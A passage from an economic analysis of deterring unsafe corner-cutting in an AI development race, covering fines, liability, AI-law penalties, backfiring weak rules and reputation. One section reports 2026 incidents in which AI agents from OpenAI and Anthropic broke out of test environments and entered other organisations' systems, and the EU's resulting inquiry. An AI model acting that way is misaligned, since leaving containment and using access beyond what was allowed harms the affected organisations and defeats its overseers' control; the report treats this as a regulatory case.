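The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. They also depend on the assumption that a country loses once its rival overtakes it during the pause. In his calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, because the rival's own research is much slower. If only reaching that level first counted, a secret advance by the follower would not be decisive, and the threat of retaliation would not have to come so quickly.

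## Fines and liability: how large, how likely, how soon

The threat of retaliation deters only firms that expect the race to continue, and carrying it out makes the other competitors less careful too. A state fine falls only on the offender and doesn't require rivals to cut their own safety work. If the fine is large and likely enough, it can deter even a firm that doesn't care about the next round.

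### When a fine deters

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, modelled an offender as someone who weighs what an offence brings against what it is likely to cost. If an offence brings a gain *g* and leads to a fine *F* with probability *q*, it does not pay when

*qF* > *g*

For a firm that looks only at its average profit, a fine of 10 imposed one time in five deters any violation that gains less than 2, and so does a fine of 4 imposed half the time. The second costs the state more because it requires more inspectors. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that Becker counted the cost of enforcement along with the harm from crime, so that the best policy leaves some crime undeterred.

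A regulator can also base the fine on the harm instead of the gain. If skipping a test harms outsiders by 2 and the authorities catch one offender in four, a fine of 8 gives an expected fine of 2, equal to the harm. A firm then skips the test only when it gains more than outsiders lose, which avoids over-regulation. However, the harm is hard to estimate for a new technology.

Suppose the two firms earn 3 each when both are safe and 1 each when both are unsafe, as before, but each now faces an expected sanction of *x* for every round in which it is unsafe. An unsafe firm then earns 5 − *x* against a safe rival and 1 − *x* against an unsafe one.

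| Expected sanction | Best reply to a safe rival | Best reply to an unsafe rival | Result of a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1** | Unsafe | Unsafe | Both unsafe |
| **Between 1 and 2** | Unsafe | Safe | One safe, one unsafe |
| **Above 2** | Safe | Safe | Both safe |

In the middle range, each firm wants to be the only one that cuts corners. At *x* = 1.5, the unsafe firm earns 3.5 and the safe one earns nothing. There is also an equilibrium in which each firm plays safe with probability *x* − 1, so at *x* = 1.5 both firms are safe in only a quarter of rounds.

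A fine below 1 changes nothing in a single round, but it helps firms that meet repeatedly. A firm that breaks a trigger-strategy agreement now gains 2 − *x* at once and loses 2 + *x* in every later round, so the threat of retaliation deters it if

δ ≥ (2 − *x*)/4

The required discount factor falls from 0.5 without a fine to 0.375 at an expected sanction of *x* = 0.5, and to 0.25 at *x* = 1. The firm in the last section that saw an even chance of the race ending within a year had a discount factor of 0.475. It cheats without a fine but stays safe once the expected sanction passes 0.1. If the fine were the only deterrent, the expected sanction would have to be 20 times as large. A fine also partly offsets slow detection. If cheating stays hidden for three rounds, an expected sanction of 1 lowers the required discount factor from 0.79 to 0.63.

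Weak fines can support cooperation between firms that already have some reason to cooperate, as long as the fines do not reduce the firms' own sense of obligation.

### Why a race is expensive to police

Cutting corners in a race improves a firm's chance of winning, and even a small improvement is worth a lot when the prize is large. For example, a firm with a turnover of 50 billion dollars might raise its chance of winning a 100 billion dollar prize by 5 percentage points if it skips some safety tests. The expected gain is 5 billion dollars, but if the law caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover, the firm can be fined at most 1.5 billion.

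| Chance that the firm pays the maximum | Expected sanction | Share of the gain it offsets | Fine that would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | $1.5 billion | 30% | $5 billion |
| **50%** | $0.75 billion | 15% | $10 billion |
| **20%** | $0.3 billion | 6% | $25 billion |

Even if a fine at the cap were certain, it would deter only shortcuts that raise the firm's chance of winning by up to 1.5 percentage points. The same cap would be ample in an ordinary market, where the firm might be competing for a few billion. It would also be enough in this race if the firm expected the shortcut to cost it another 3.5 billion in other ways, such as through its own accidents or lost customers. These figures, including the prize, are invented to show the proportions.

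Delay weakens a fine mainly because the race may be over before the firm has to pay. The winner pays out of the prize and keeps the rest, while the loser may have nothing left to pay with. If the firm in the illustration has a 40 per cent chance of winning and would otherwise go bankrupt, a fine of 1.5 billion that is certain to be imposed costs it only 0.6 billion on average. Discounting has a smaller effect, since at 5 per cent a year a fine that arrives two years late still costs the firm about 90 per cent of what an immediate one would. Delay also weakens deterrence where firms imitate one another, because an offender that has not yet paid looks like a success worth copying.

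### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Even with perfect courts, liability deters injurers less when their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause, a problem analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). Someone with 30,000 dollars treats a liability of 100,000 dollars like one of 30,000, because they can't pay more than they have. An electricity company worth 100 million dollars may likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it can lose only the 100 million.

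How much this weakens the incentive to be careful depends on the liability rule. Suppose a precaution costs 2 million dollars and lowers the chance of a 100 million dollar accident from 10 to 5 per cent. It prevents 5 million dollars of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Consider a firm with assets of 30 million under each rule:

- Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes. The precaution saves it 5 per cent of 30 million, or 1.5 million, so it does without.
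- Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. The precaution frees it from liability altogether, which saves it 10 per cent of 30 million, or 3 million, so it takes the precaution.

In this example, a firm needs assets of 40 million to be careful under strict liability but only 20 million under negligence. Shavell shows this advantage of the negligence rule is general. But a court has to know what proper care was, which is difficult when the technology is new. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may go ahead with a project whose dangers exceed its benefits.

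A large AI developer is worth far more than Shavell's electricity company, but the argument applies to any harm greater than the firm's own value. It is strongest for a firm that has borrowed heavily to stay in the race and will fail if it loses.

### Penalties that keep their force

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation. If victims succeed in only one case out of four, total damages of four times the harm make the firm's expected payment equal to the harm. The extra damages have no effect once the harm alone exceeds the firm's assets. Punitive damages can still help if courts impose them after smaller accidents that show the same carelessness, when the firm can still pay.

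Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay in advance, through its premium, for harm it could not cover afterwards. Shavell cautions that this improves safety only if the insurer can observe precautions and price them. In his example, an electricity company has assets of 200 million dollars and a compulsory policy for a billion. If its premium does not depend on inspections, it may skip them, whereas without insurance it would have its own 200 million at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about care, and also warns that such requirements can keep firms with few assets out of activities they ought to undertake. For example, a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars but have an expected cost of only 100,000. Requiring its owner to hold 2 million would exclude firms that could pay the expected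 cost.

The state can also make safety work a condition of operating and withdraw the licence of a firm that skips it. This penalty grows with the prize. Suppose the illustrative firm cuts corners and raises its chance of winning the 100 billion from one in three to 38.3 per cent. Without a licence it would lose an expected 38.3 billion, so a 13 per cent chance of losing the licence is enough to cancel the 5 billion gain. The penalty for exclusion from a single market is proportional to that market's share of the prize. If the share is a fifth, the chance of exclusion has to be about 65 per cent to cancel the gain. Both threats depend on whether firms believe that a government would punish a leading company, especially one with foreign rivals.

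A regulator can also order an offender to pause development. In Gan's main case, with three evenly matched labs, each month of delay lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. A three-month pause would therefore remove the offender's whole 5-point advantage, whatever the prize is worth. If the authorities caught half of all offenders, the pause would have to last six months to have the same expected effect. It would have to come before the race ends and cover research, since a firm banned only from selling could still build its lead.

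American pollution enforcement already imposes higher costs on companies through orders than through fines. In fiscal year 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collected $168 million in fines, while its enforcement actions required companies to spend about $19 billion on pollution control, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*.

Shavell also discusses extending liability to parent companies and shareholders, which helps if they have assets and can control the firm's actions, and criminal penalties for people who would not be careful if only their assets were at risk. Caps on a company's fines and limits on its assets do not weaken the deterrent effect of prison, though imprisonment is costly for society.

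### What the AI laws penalise

Current AI laws rely mainly on capped fines. *Article 101* of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the broad models on which companies build chatbots and agents, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the previous year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any firm with a turnover above 500 million euros. The 7 per cent cited in some press reports is the Act's ceiling for other kinds of violation.

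The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or supplies false information, ignores a measure that the Commission requests, or refuses access for an evaluation. Before deciding, the Commission must send the firm its preliminary findings and hear the firm's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

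Two American states set much lower limits on fines for developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets the state attorney general seek up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and up to 3 million for each later one (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). California's SB 53 allows up to 1 million dollars per violation (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

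| | Highest fine | For the illustrative firm with $50 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1.5 billion |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | $1 million, then $3 million each | $1 million for a first violation |
| **California, SB 53** | $1 million per violation | $1 million |

New York would have to prove nearly 1,700 separate violations to offset a gain of 5 billion dollars, and California would have to prove 5,000. Morrison Foerster's briefing *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties from 10 million and 30 million dollars, and an analysis by the California State Assembly records a cut from 10 million to 1 million in California. Even the original penalties would have made little difference to a firm in a race of this size, since 10 million is 0.2 per cent of the gain.

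The state laws also punish a narrower kind of conduct. Both make a developer liable for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false statement that the law forbids, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own published safety framework, but not for causing harm as such. Firms that promise more in their frameworks are therefore more exposed to penalties. Victims cannot sue under the New York law, so they must rely on ordinary liability law, where a firm may be unable to pay. The state penalties mainly support disclosure, so it makes more sense to compare them with the small cost of publishing and reporting than with the value of winning a race.

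### The European Commission's first case

The first test of the European fines concerns the summer 2026 break-ins, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that by 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its officials were in talks with both firms, which had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. The Commission also added 38 staff to its AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and both steps raise the chance of detection.

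In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Office sent each firm two requests and received the replies on 24 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies, and how the firms had since changed their risk assessments. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies. About five months after the first disclosure, the Commission had not formally opened a case or reached preliminary findings.

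Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, and that this happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents may also show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act obliges providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them.

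These arguments have different effects on deterrence. If the Act applies only after a model escapes, a firm that skimps on containment may avoid a sanction by luck. If careless testing leads to an escape one time in ten, the expected sanction is a tenth of what it would be if the firm were liable for the carelessness. If the exemption covers escapes as well, the expected sanction for unsafe testing is zero, however high the cap. Much of a race takes place before release, so how this dispute is resolved may matter more than whether the cap is 3 or 7 per cent.

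### Evidence that fines change conduct

The best evidence on fines comes from pollution control, where regulators have inspected the same plants and recorded their discharges for decades. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities. Each mill had to report its monthly discharges of two pollutants, which its permit limited. Between 1988 and 1996 the authorities made 2,132 inspections, recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

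Shimshack and Ward estimated how a mill's chance of violating its limits changed after its regulator fined it or another mill in the same state. They allowed for lasting differences between mills and for inspectors' tendency to visit mills they suspect. In the year after a fine, the violation rate across the state fell by about two thirds. Almost all of this came from a general effect of 64 per cent on every mill in the state, and the fined mill responded only slightly more. The general effect shrank to 27 per cent in the second year. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine.

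The study attributes the general effect to learning. Mills do not know how strict their regulator is, so they watch what it does to their neighbours. A fine on one mill raises every mill's estimate of *q*, the chance of paying. The size of the fine seems to have mattered less, since a fine 10 per cent larger was associated with only about 1 per cent fewer violations.

The mills reported their own discharges, so fines might have led them to falsify their reports. But Shimshack and Ward found no difference in the violations mills reported after a fine, whether or not an inspector was present. Employees responsible for false reports also faced prison sentences. A more serious limitation is that the estimates rest on 24 fines by eight authorities, and the effect of a fine ranged from 31 to 75 per cent between states.

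Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the empirical studies in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and also found that enforcement lowers total emissions as well as the number of violations. Firms the government has already targeted are substantially less likely to offend again, according to a summary of the review in The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Enforcement to Reduce Pollution*. The fall in emissions is striking because most plants were already well within the law. The mills in the 2005 study discharged on average about 35 per cent of what their permits allowed.

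Researchers know less about whether raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, notes that earlier field studies estimated the two effects separately without formally comparing them, and that experimental findings conflict. The answer matters most to regulators whose fines are capped, because they can raise only the chance of punishment.

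Fines work better against paper mills than against competitors in a technology race. A mill that exceeds its limit for a month saves some money on treatment but gains no lasting lead over its rivals. The limit is a number and the breach appears in a monthly report, yet the average fine still took more than five months to be imposed. In an AI race the gain is larger, and regulators have no comparable number to check. The learning effect could still carry over, because a handful of labs will follow the Commission's first case closely. A fine would raise every lab's estimate of the risk, but if the case fails because of the research exemption, the labs will learn that they can test without being penalised.

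### Why firms comply when fines are small

Becker's condition does not easily explain why the paper mills complied. The authorities imposed 24 fines for 423 violations, an average of about 2,700 dollars per violation, yet only slightly more than 2 per cent of mills were in violation in an average month. The economist Winston Harrington studied this kind of puzzle in 1988. As *Regulatory dealing* restates it, the EPA rarely pursued violators and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, but firms still complied much of the time.

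Harrington argued that a regulator can treat firms differently according to their record. It inspects most firms rarely and leniently, and moves those it catches to a watch list with more inspections and higher fines. A firm can get off the list by passing inspections. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* explains that the penalty for an offence is therefore larger than the immediate fine, because the firm also faces closer scrutiny later.

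In a numerical example, compliance costs a firm 10 per period. Firms in good standing face a 10 per cent chance of inspection, and if caught violating they pay nothing but go on a watch list. Listed firms face a 40 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 20, so a violation costs them 8 on average. That is less than the 10 it costs to comply, and without the list a firm would never comply.

Suppose that, with the list, one clean inspection in four restores a firm's good standing. With a discount factor of 0.95, being on the list costs a firm about 42 more over time than being off it. A listed firm that violates saves 2 now but gives up a 10 per cent chance of release, which is worth about 4. It therefore complies until the regulator releases it, then violates until it is caught at the next inspection. In the long run it complies half the time and never pays a fine.

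Raymond (1999) shows in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's result may not hold when the regulator is uncertain about firms' compliance costs. Harrington had assumed identical firms whose costs the regulator knows. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had people play the game in a laboratory, moving between two inspection groups. Compliance changed less sharply with the incentives than the model predicts, which they attribute to people's limited ability to calculate.

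*Regulatory dealing* suggests another explanation for the puzzle, which is that the agency tolerates some offences in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Shimshack and Ward mention a further possibility, that a fined firm may also suffer bad publicity and damaged relations with the regulator.

The watch list also works only on firms that expect to be around long enough to suffer the extra scrutiny. In the example, a listed firm complies only if its discount factor is at least 0.77. The firm in the last section that saw a 30 per cent chance of the race ending within a year had a yearly factor of 0.67, so it would violate throughout if the regulator reviewed its list once a year. In a short race, a regulator cannot rely on small fines and the threat of later scrutiny, and has to threaten a loss that the firm would suffer before the race ends.

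## When weak or partial rules make things worse

A weak rule can leave an industry less safe than no rule at all if companies respond by doing less safety work than they otherwise would have. In Becker's framework, by contrast, a fine too small to deter does no harm, because the firm pays it and carries on as before.

### How a low minimum can reduce safety

For many AI products, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, ask which of the two a safety rule should bind. In their game, the developer first decides how much safety to build in. The specialist can add to this but not reduce it, and the two split the revenue in fixed proportions. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the finished product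 or both. If either company finds its minimum too costly and drops out, neither earns anything.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a simpler game from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), a preprint of the same title, in which the companies choose only safety. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 1, which two companies split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Each company adds 0.25 units, because adding more would raise its costs by more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.19.

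Now suppose a rule requires the finished product to reach at least 0.4, which it already does. The developer can respond in two ways:

- It can go on adding 0.25. The specialist also adds 0.25, and the developer earns 0.19 as before.
- It can add nothing, which leaves the specialist to supply the whole 0.4. This costs the specialist 0.16 and brings it 0.20, so it stays in the market. The developer also receives 0.20 and has spent nothing.

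The developer therefore stops its safety work, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Without the rule, the developer would not gain by stopping, because the specialist would add only its usual 0.25 and the developer would earn 0.125.

A company does better by doing nothing whenever half the minimum exceeds 0.1875, so the rule backfires if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum has no effect. The table shows how the two companies behave under several rules.

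| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **Product at least 0.3** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **Product at least 0.4** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| **Product at least 1** | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| **Developer at least 0.5, product at least 1** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

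The range of harmful minimums depends on how the companies share the revenue. If the developer receives 20 per cent, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.5. If the developer receives 80 per cent, it starts at about 0.30, because the developer then has more to gain from the specialist's work. With an equal split, minimums between 75 and 100 per cent of what the market already delivers are harmful. This is a problem because a rule that requires current practice, or slightly less, is often the easiest to pass.

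A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because the product has to be at least as safe as before. A minimum that binds only the developer cannot backfire either, because nobody else has an obligation that the developer could exploit. If the market would supply no safety without a rule, a minimum cannot reduce safety. A minimum for the developer also limits the damage from a weak minimum for the product. When the developer must add at least 0.2, only product minimums between 0.455 and 0.5 are harmful, and when it must add at least 0.25, its unregulated amount, none are.

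### Why both companies may welcome a stricter rule

The last row of the table shows that minimums on both companies can double safety and raise both profits. The companies could not reach this result on their own, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue. Even if each promised to add 0.5, the specialist would do better to add only 0.25 once the developer had finished its part. The developer would foresee this and add less too. Binding minimums prevent both from doing so, which gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

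In the 2026 version, companies choose both safety and performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of the investment, some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever both companies would invest in both qualities without regulation. They also solve one example for 105,651 pairs of minimums, ranging from no rule to a minimum of 2.5 for the product, five times the unregulated level. Safety falls in one region of this range, and both companies gain in another.

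By the model's formulas, the harmful region takes up less than 1 per cent of the area in the sweep, though that share would be larger if the grid stopped at more modest rules. The example uses equal costs, equal revenue from safety and performance, and an equal split, and none of these values comes from data. Laufer and colleagues present their results as showing that such effects can arise, not as measuring any existing law. When they let the companies renegotiate the split after learning of the rule, harmful rules still existed, but in a narrow range and with modest effects on safety.

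*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider serving several competing firms and finds that a minimum safety requirement on either the provider or the firms raises safety or leaves it unchanged. Tsoy attributes the earlier backfiring result to a model with simplified costs and no competition or detailed bargaining.

Assumptions about how downstream companies respond to less safety work, and about when payment is agreed, account for much of the disagreement. In the simpler game of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds the same amount of safety work whatever it receives, so the product is less safe when the developer does less. Tsoy's firms pay for accidents, and each extra unit of safety work prevents fewer of them, so each firm tops up to a target level and makes up the whole difference if the provider does less. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its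 fee after doing its safety work, so leaving more for customers to do lowers the fee. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies agree beforehand how to split the revenue, and the developer does not share the specialist's extra costs.

Tsoy's result covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot's bad advice about cancelling a booking, but not catastrophes. It also assumes perfect enforcement, and even then a strict minimum standard lowers profits and may lead firms to give up the technology or the provider to leave the market.

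The New York and California laws described earlier apply to general-purpose developers and mainly require disclosure, so this kind of backfiring is not the main concern with them. The risk would be greater under a law that set a modest standard for hospitals or banks using AI but imposed no requirements on the companies that build the models.

### When safer technology invites bolder use

A safety improvement can also lead the competitor that has it to take more risk elsewhere. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing to deploy a weapon or other strategic technology. Each state can deploy its most powerful version now, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait to learn more. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.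 The payoff is 0 for winning, −0.3 for losing in the paper's low-enmity example, and −1 for each state if there is a disaster.

One state starts ahead. The weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time the leader uses it, and the question is what happens as the most powerful version becomes safer. Solving the example for the least dangerous equilibrium gives these results:

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
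|---|---|---|
| **22%** | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| **18%** | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; both use the powerful one if they draw level | 9% |
| **16%** | Both use their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| **5%** | Both use their most powerful version at once | 5% |

Cutting the risk of the powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent makes states willing to use it, which quadruples the chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues place the two changes in behaviour at risks of about 20 and 17 per cent. Below 17 per cent both states use the powerful version, so further improvements reduce the danger. But even making it as safe as the weaker version would leave the chance of disaster slightly above its starting level. Improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states deploy dangerous versions anyway.

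Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the rise and fall in risk occurs when the states are level, and they check it numerically when one is ahead. They assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. If the states were already using the powerful version at 22 per cent because each expected the other to, making it safer would simply reduce the risk.

In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is fairly capable and very hostile gambles on its immature technology, and becomes more careful if it catches up. A rule that held back only one competitor could therefore raise the danger to everyone if it kept such a state slightly behind. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, it waits instead of gambling, and a gap is safer than a tie.

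Commercial labs can offset safety gains by moving faster. In his main case, Gan fixes the share of computing power that three racing labs devote to safety at 5 per cent. He also imposes higher shares on all three and lets them choose how much to spend on capability research.

| Computing power spent on safety | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 50% | 75% |
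| **10%** | 59% | 67.5% |
| **25%** | 75% | 53.6% |

Labs speed up because, when they know more about safety, delay reduces the danger by less. Each lab still gains as much from arriving early, so it raises its research until another month's delay is again only just worth accepting. In the last row, research stops at 75 per cent because safety takes up the other 25 per cent, leaving nothing for customers.

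If the labs had kept research at 50 per cent, a safety share of 25 per cent would have lowered the chance of catastrophe to about 46 per cent. Moving faster therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk. The proportion is similar when safety research becomes more productive instead. If each month of it yields 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at unchanged speed, but the labs raise their research share to 61 per cent and the risk ends up at 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction.

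None of the imposed safety shares in this table makes matters worse, so the labs in Gan's model offset only part of the benefit of safety rules. A rule that also set a common pace would achieve far more. With a 25 per cent safety share, it would cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent.

### The evidence from car safety

The best-known claim that people cancel out the benefits of safety rules is about cars. From the mid-1960s, American regulations required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protective features. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to project the death rate and found that the actual rate was no lower. He argued that drivers had responded to the protection by driving more dangerously, so fewer car occupants died but there were more accidents and more pedestrian deaths.

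Later studies found that riskier driving offset much less of the safety benefit. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states as their belt use changed. Greater use reduced deaths, although by less than the government had estimated, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers became careless. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied professional stock-car racing, where drivers have an unusually strong reason to drive faster when they are better protected. Drivers took more risks as their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

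Partial offsetting, as in Gan's model, therefore has better support than complete offsetting. However, driving is a weak test of Stafford and colleagues' result. Drivers can adjust gradually by going slightly faster, whereas a government that fields a weapon it had kept in storage takes a large step at once. A small improvement can trigger such a step if the decision was already close, and these reversals would be hard to find in road statistics.

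### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Governments can also influence a race by changing the price of inputs such as computing power. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can make its system harder to keep safe.

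Three numbers determine whether dearer computing power helps. α measures how strongly safety responds to computing power spent on it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder better performance makes safety. If a developer doubles the computing power it spends on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, a higher price of computing power makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds of disaster fall by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5 and rise by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. A tax on computing power would therefore increase the danger where safety keeps pace with performance, because developers would cut back on safety as well as performance.

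Subsidies can backfire for the same reason. When θ is fairly high, a modest subsidy to one developer lowers safety, because it raises performance more than protection and puts pressure on the rival. A very large subsidy raises safety, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can afford to make its system safe. This second result requires a prize of fixed size, since a developer that also profits directly from better performance would keep pushing ahead even without a rival.

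Subsidising the more careful developer does not reliably help either. If one developer believes safety is hard to achieve and its rival believes it is trivially easy, subsidising the first is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. When their beliefs are closer, subsidising the first can do more harm than giving the same subsidy to its rival. If the more careful developer is instead the one that expects to lose more in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one, because a careful developer that falls behind cuts fewer corners than a reckless one would.

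Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the game at many combinations of values but did not prove them, so they give no general figure for the size of a harmful subsidy. Most of their comparisons use a subsidy that halves one developer's price. A subsidy for safety work alone is less risky. It raises safety in Tsoy's model because it makes only safety work cheaper, though the state has to fund it and distinguish safety work from other work.

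### Small penalties and the sense of obligation

The models so far assume that companies care only about their payoffs. But people also follow rules because they think they should, and a small penalty may weaken that motive. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999), participants played managers in a polluting industry whose members had agreed to limit their emissions. Those who faced a weak system of inspections and fines cooperated less than those who faced no inspections or fines.

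Further experiments in the same paper suggested why. Participants facing a weak sanction were more likely to see the choice as a business decision and compare the fine with the cost of cleaning up, while those facing no sanction were more likely to see it as an ethical decision. Once people thought in business terms, stronger sanctions did increase cooperation.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, tested a small fine outside the laboratory. For 20 weeks they counted the parents who collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under 3 dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

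One interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping teachers waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had not known how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would follow. If so, the fine weakened the centre's threat. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and because it tested only one size of fine, it can't show how large a fine would have been needed to reduce lateness.

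In the two-firm game, the range of fines that could make things worse depends on how much of the managers' own reluctance to cut corners a fine removes. A firm earns 5 by cutting corners against a safe rival and 3 by playing safe. Suppose its managers dislike cutting corners as much as they would dislike losing 2.5, so they play safe. If a fine removes that reluctance entirely, the firm cuts corners unless the expected sanction is above 2, so a smaller fine is worse than none. If the fine removes half of the reluctance, it makes things worse only when the expected sanction is below 0.75. If the managers felt no reluctance to begin with, a small fine does not make the firm's behaviour worse.

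Later research suggests that the effect is real but not general. Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weakened moral or social motives, and less often strengthened them. But Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 results from cooperation experiments and found that punishment increased cooperation on average, with a fairly large effect. Incentives can weaken people's motives and still improve their behaviour if the material effect is larger than the loss of motivation.

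Evidence from companies also shows that the day-care result does not always apply. The American paper mills described earlier broke their pollution limits far less often after their regulator fined one of them. Parents may have learned from the day-care fine that lateness cost little, while mill managers learned that their regulator was willing to act. A small fine on an AI developer could make other labs more careful if they had expected no penalty, or less careful if they had expected a severe one.

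## Reputation with customers and investors

When customers leave a careless firm, it loses only the profit it expected to earn from them, so the strength of the threat of losing them depends on prices as well as on what customers find out.

### The price that keeps a seller honest

Consider a product whose safety buyers cannot judge before they buy it. A unit costs the seller c_H to produce with care and c_L without, and it sells at a price *p* either way. A seller that cuts corners for one period saves c_H − c_L. There is a chance *d* that its customers find out and never buy from it again, which costs it a profit of *p* − c_H in every later period. At an interest rate of *r*, that lost stream is worth (*p* − c_H)/*r* today. The seller therefore stays careful if

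*d* × (*p* − c_H)/*r* ≥ c_H − c_L, which rearranges to *p* ≥ c_H + (*r*/*d*)(c_H − c_L)

The gap between the price and c_H is the reputation premium, the extra profit a trusted seller earns and would lose if customers caught it cheating. If c_H is 10, c_L is 6 and *r* is 0.1, the price has to be at least 10.4 to deter cheating when customers always discover it, and 14 when they discover it one time in ten. At a price of 14, a careful seller earns 4 every period and a careless one earns 8 until customers find out, which takes ten periods on average, and both streams of profit are worth 44 today.

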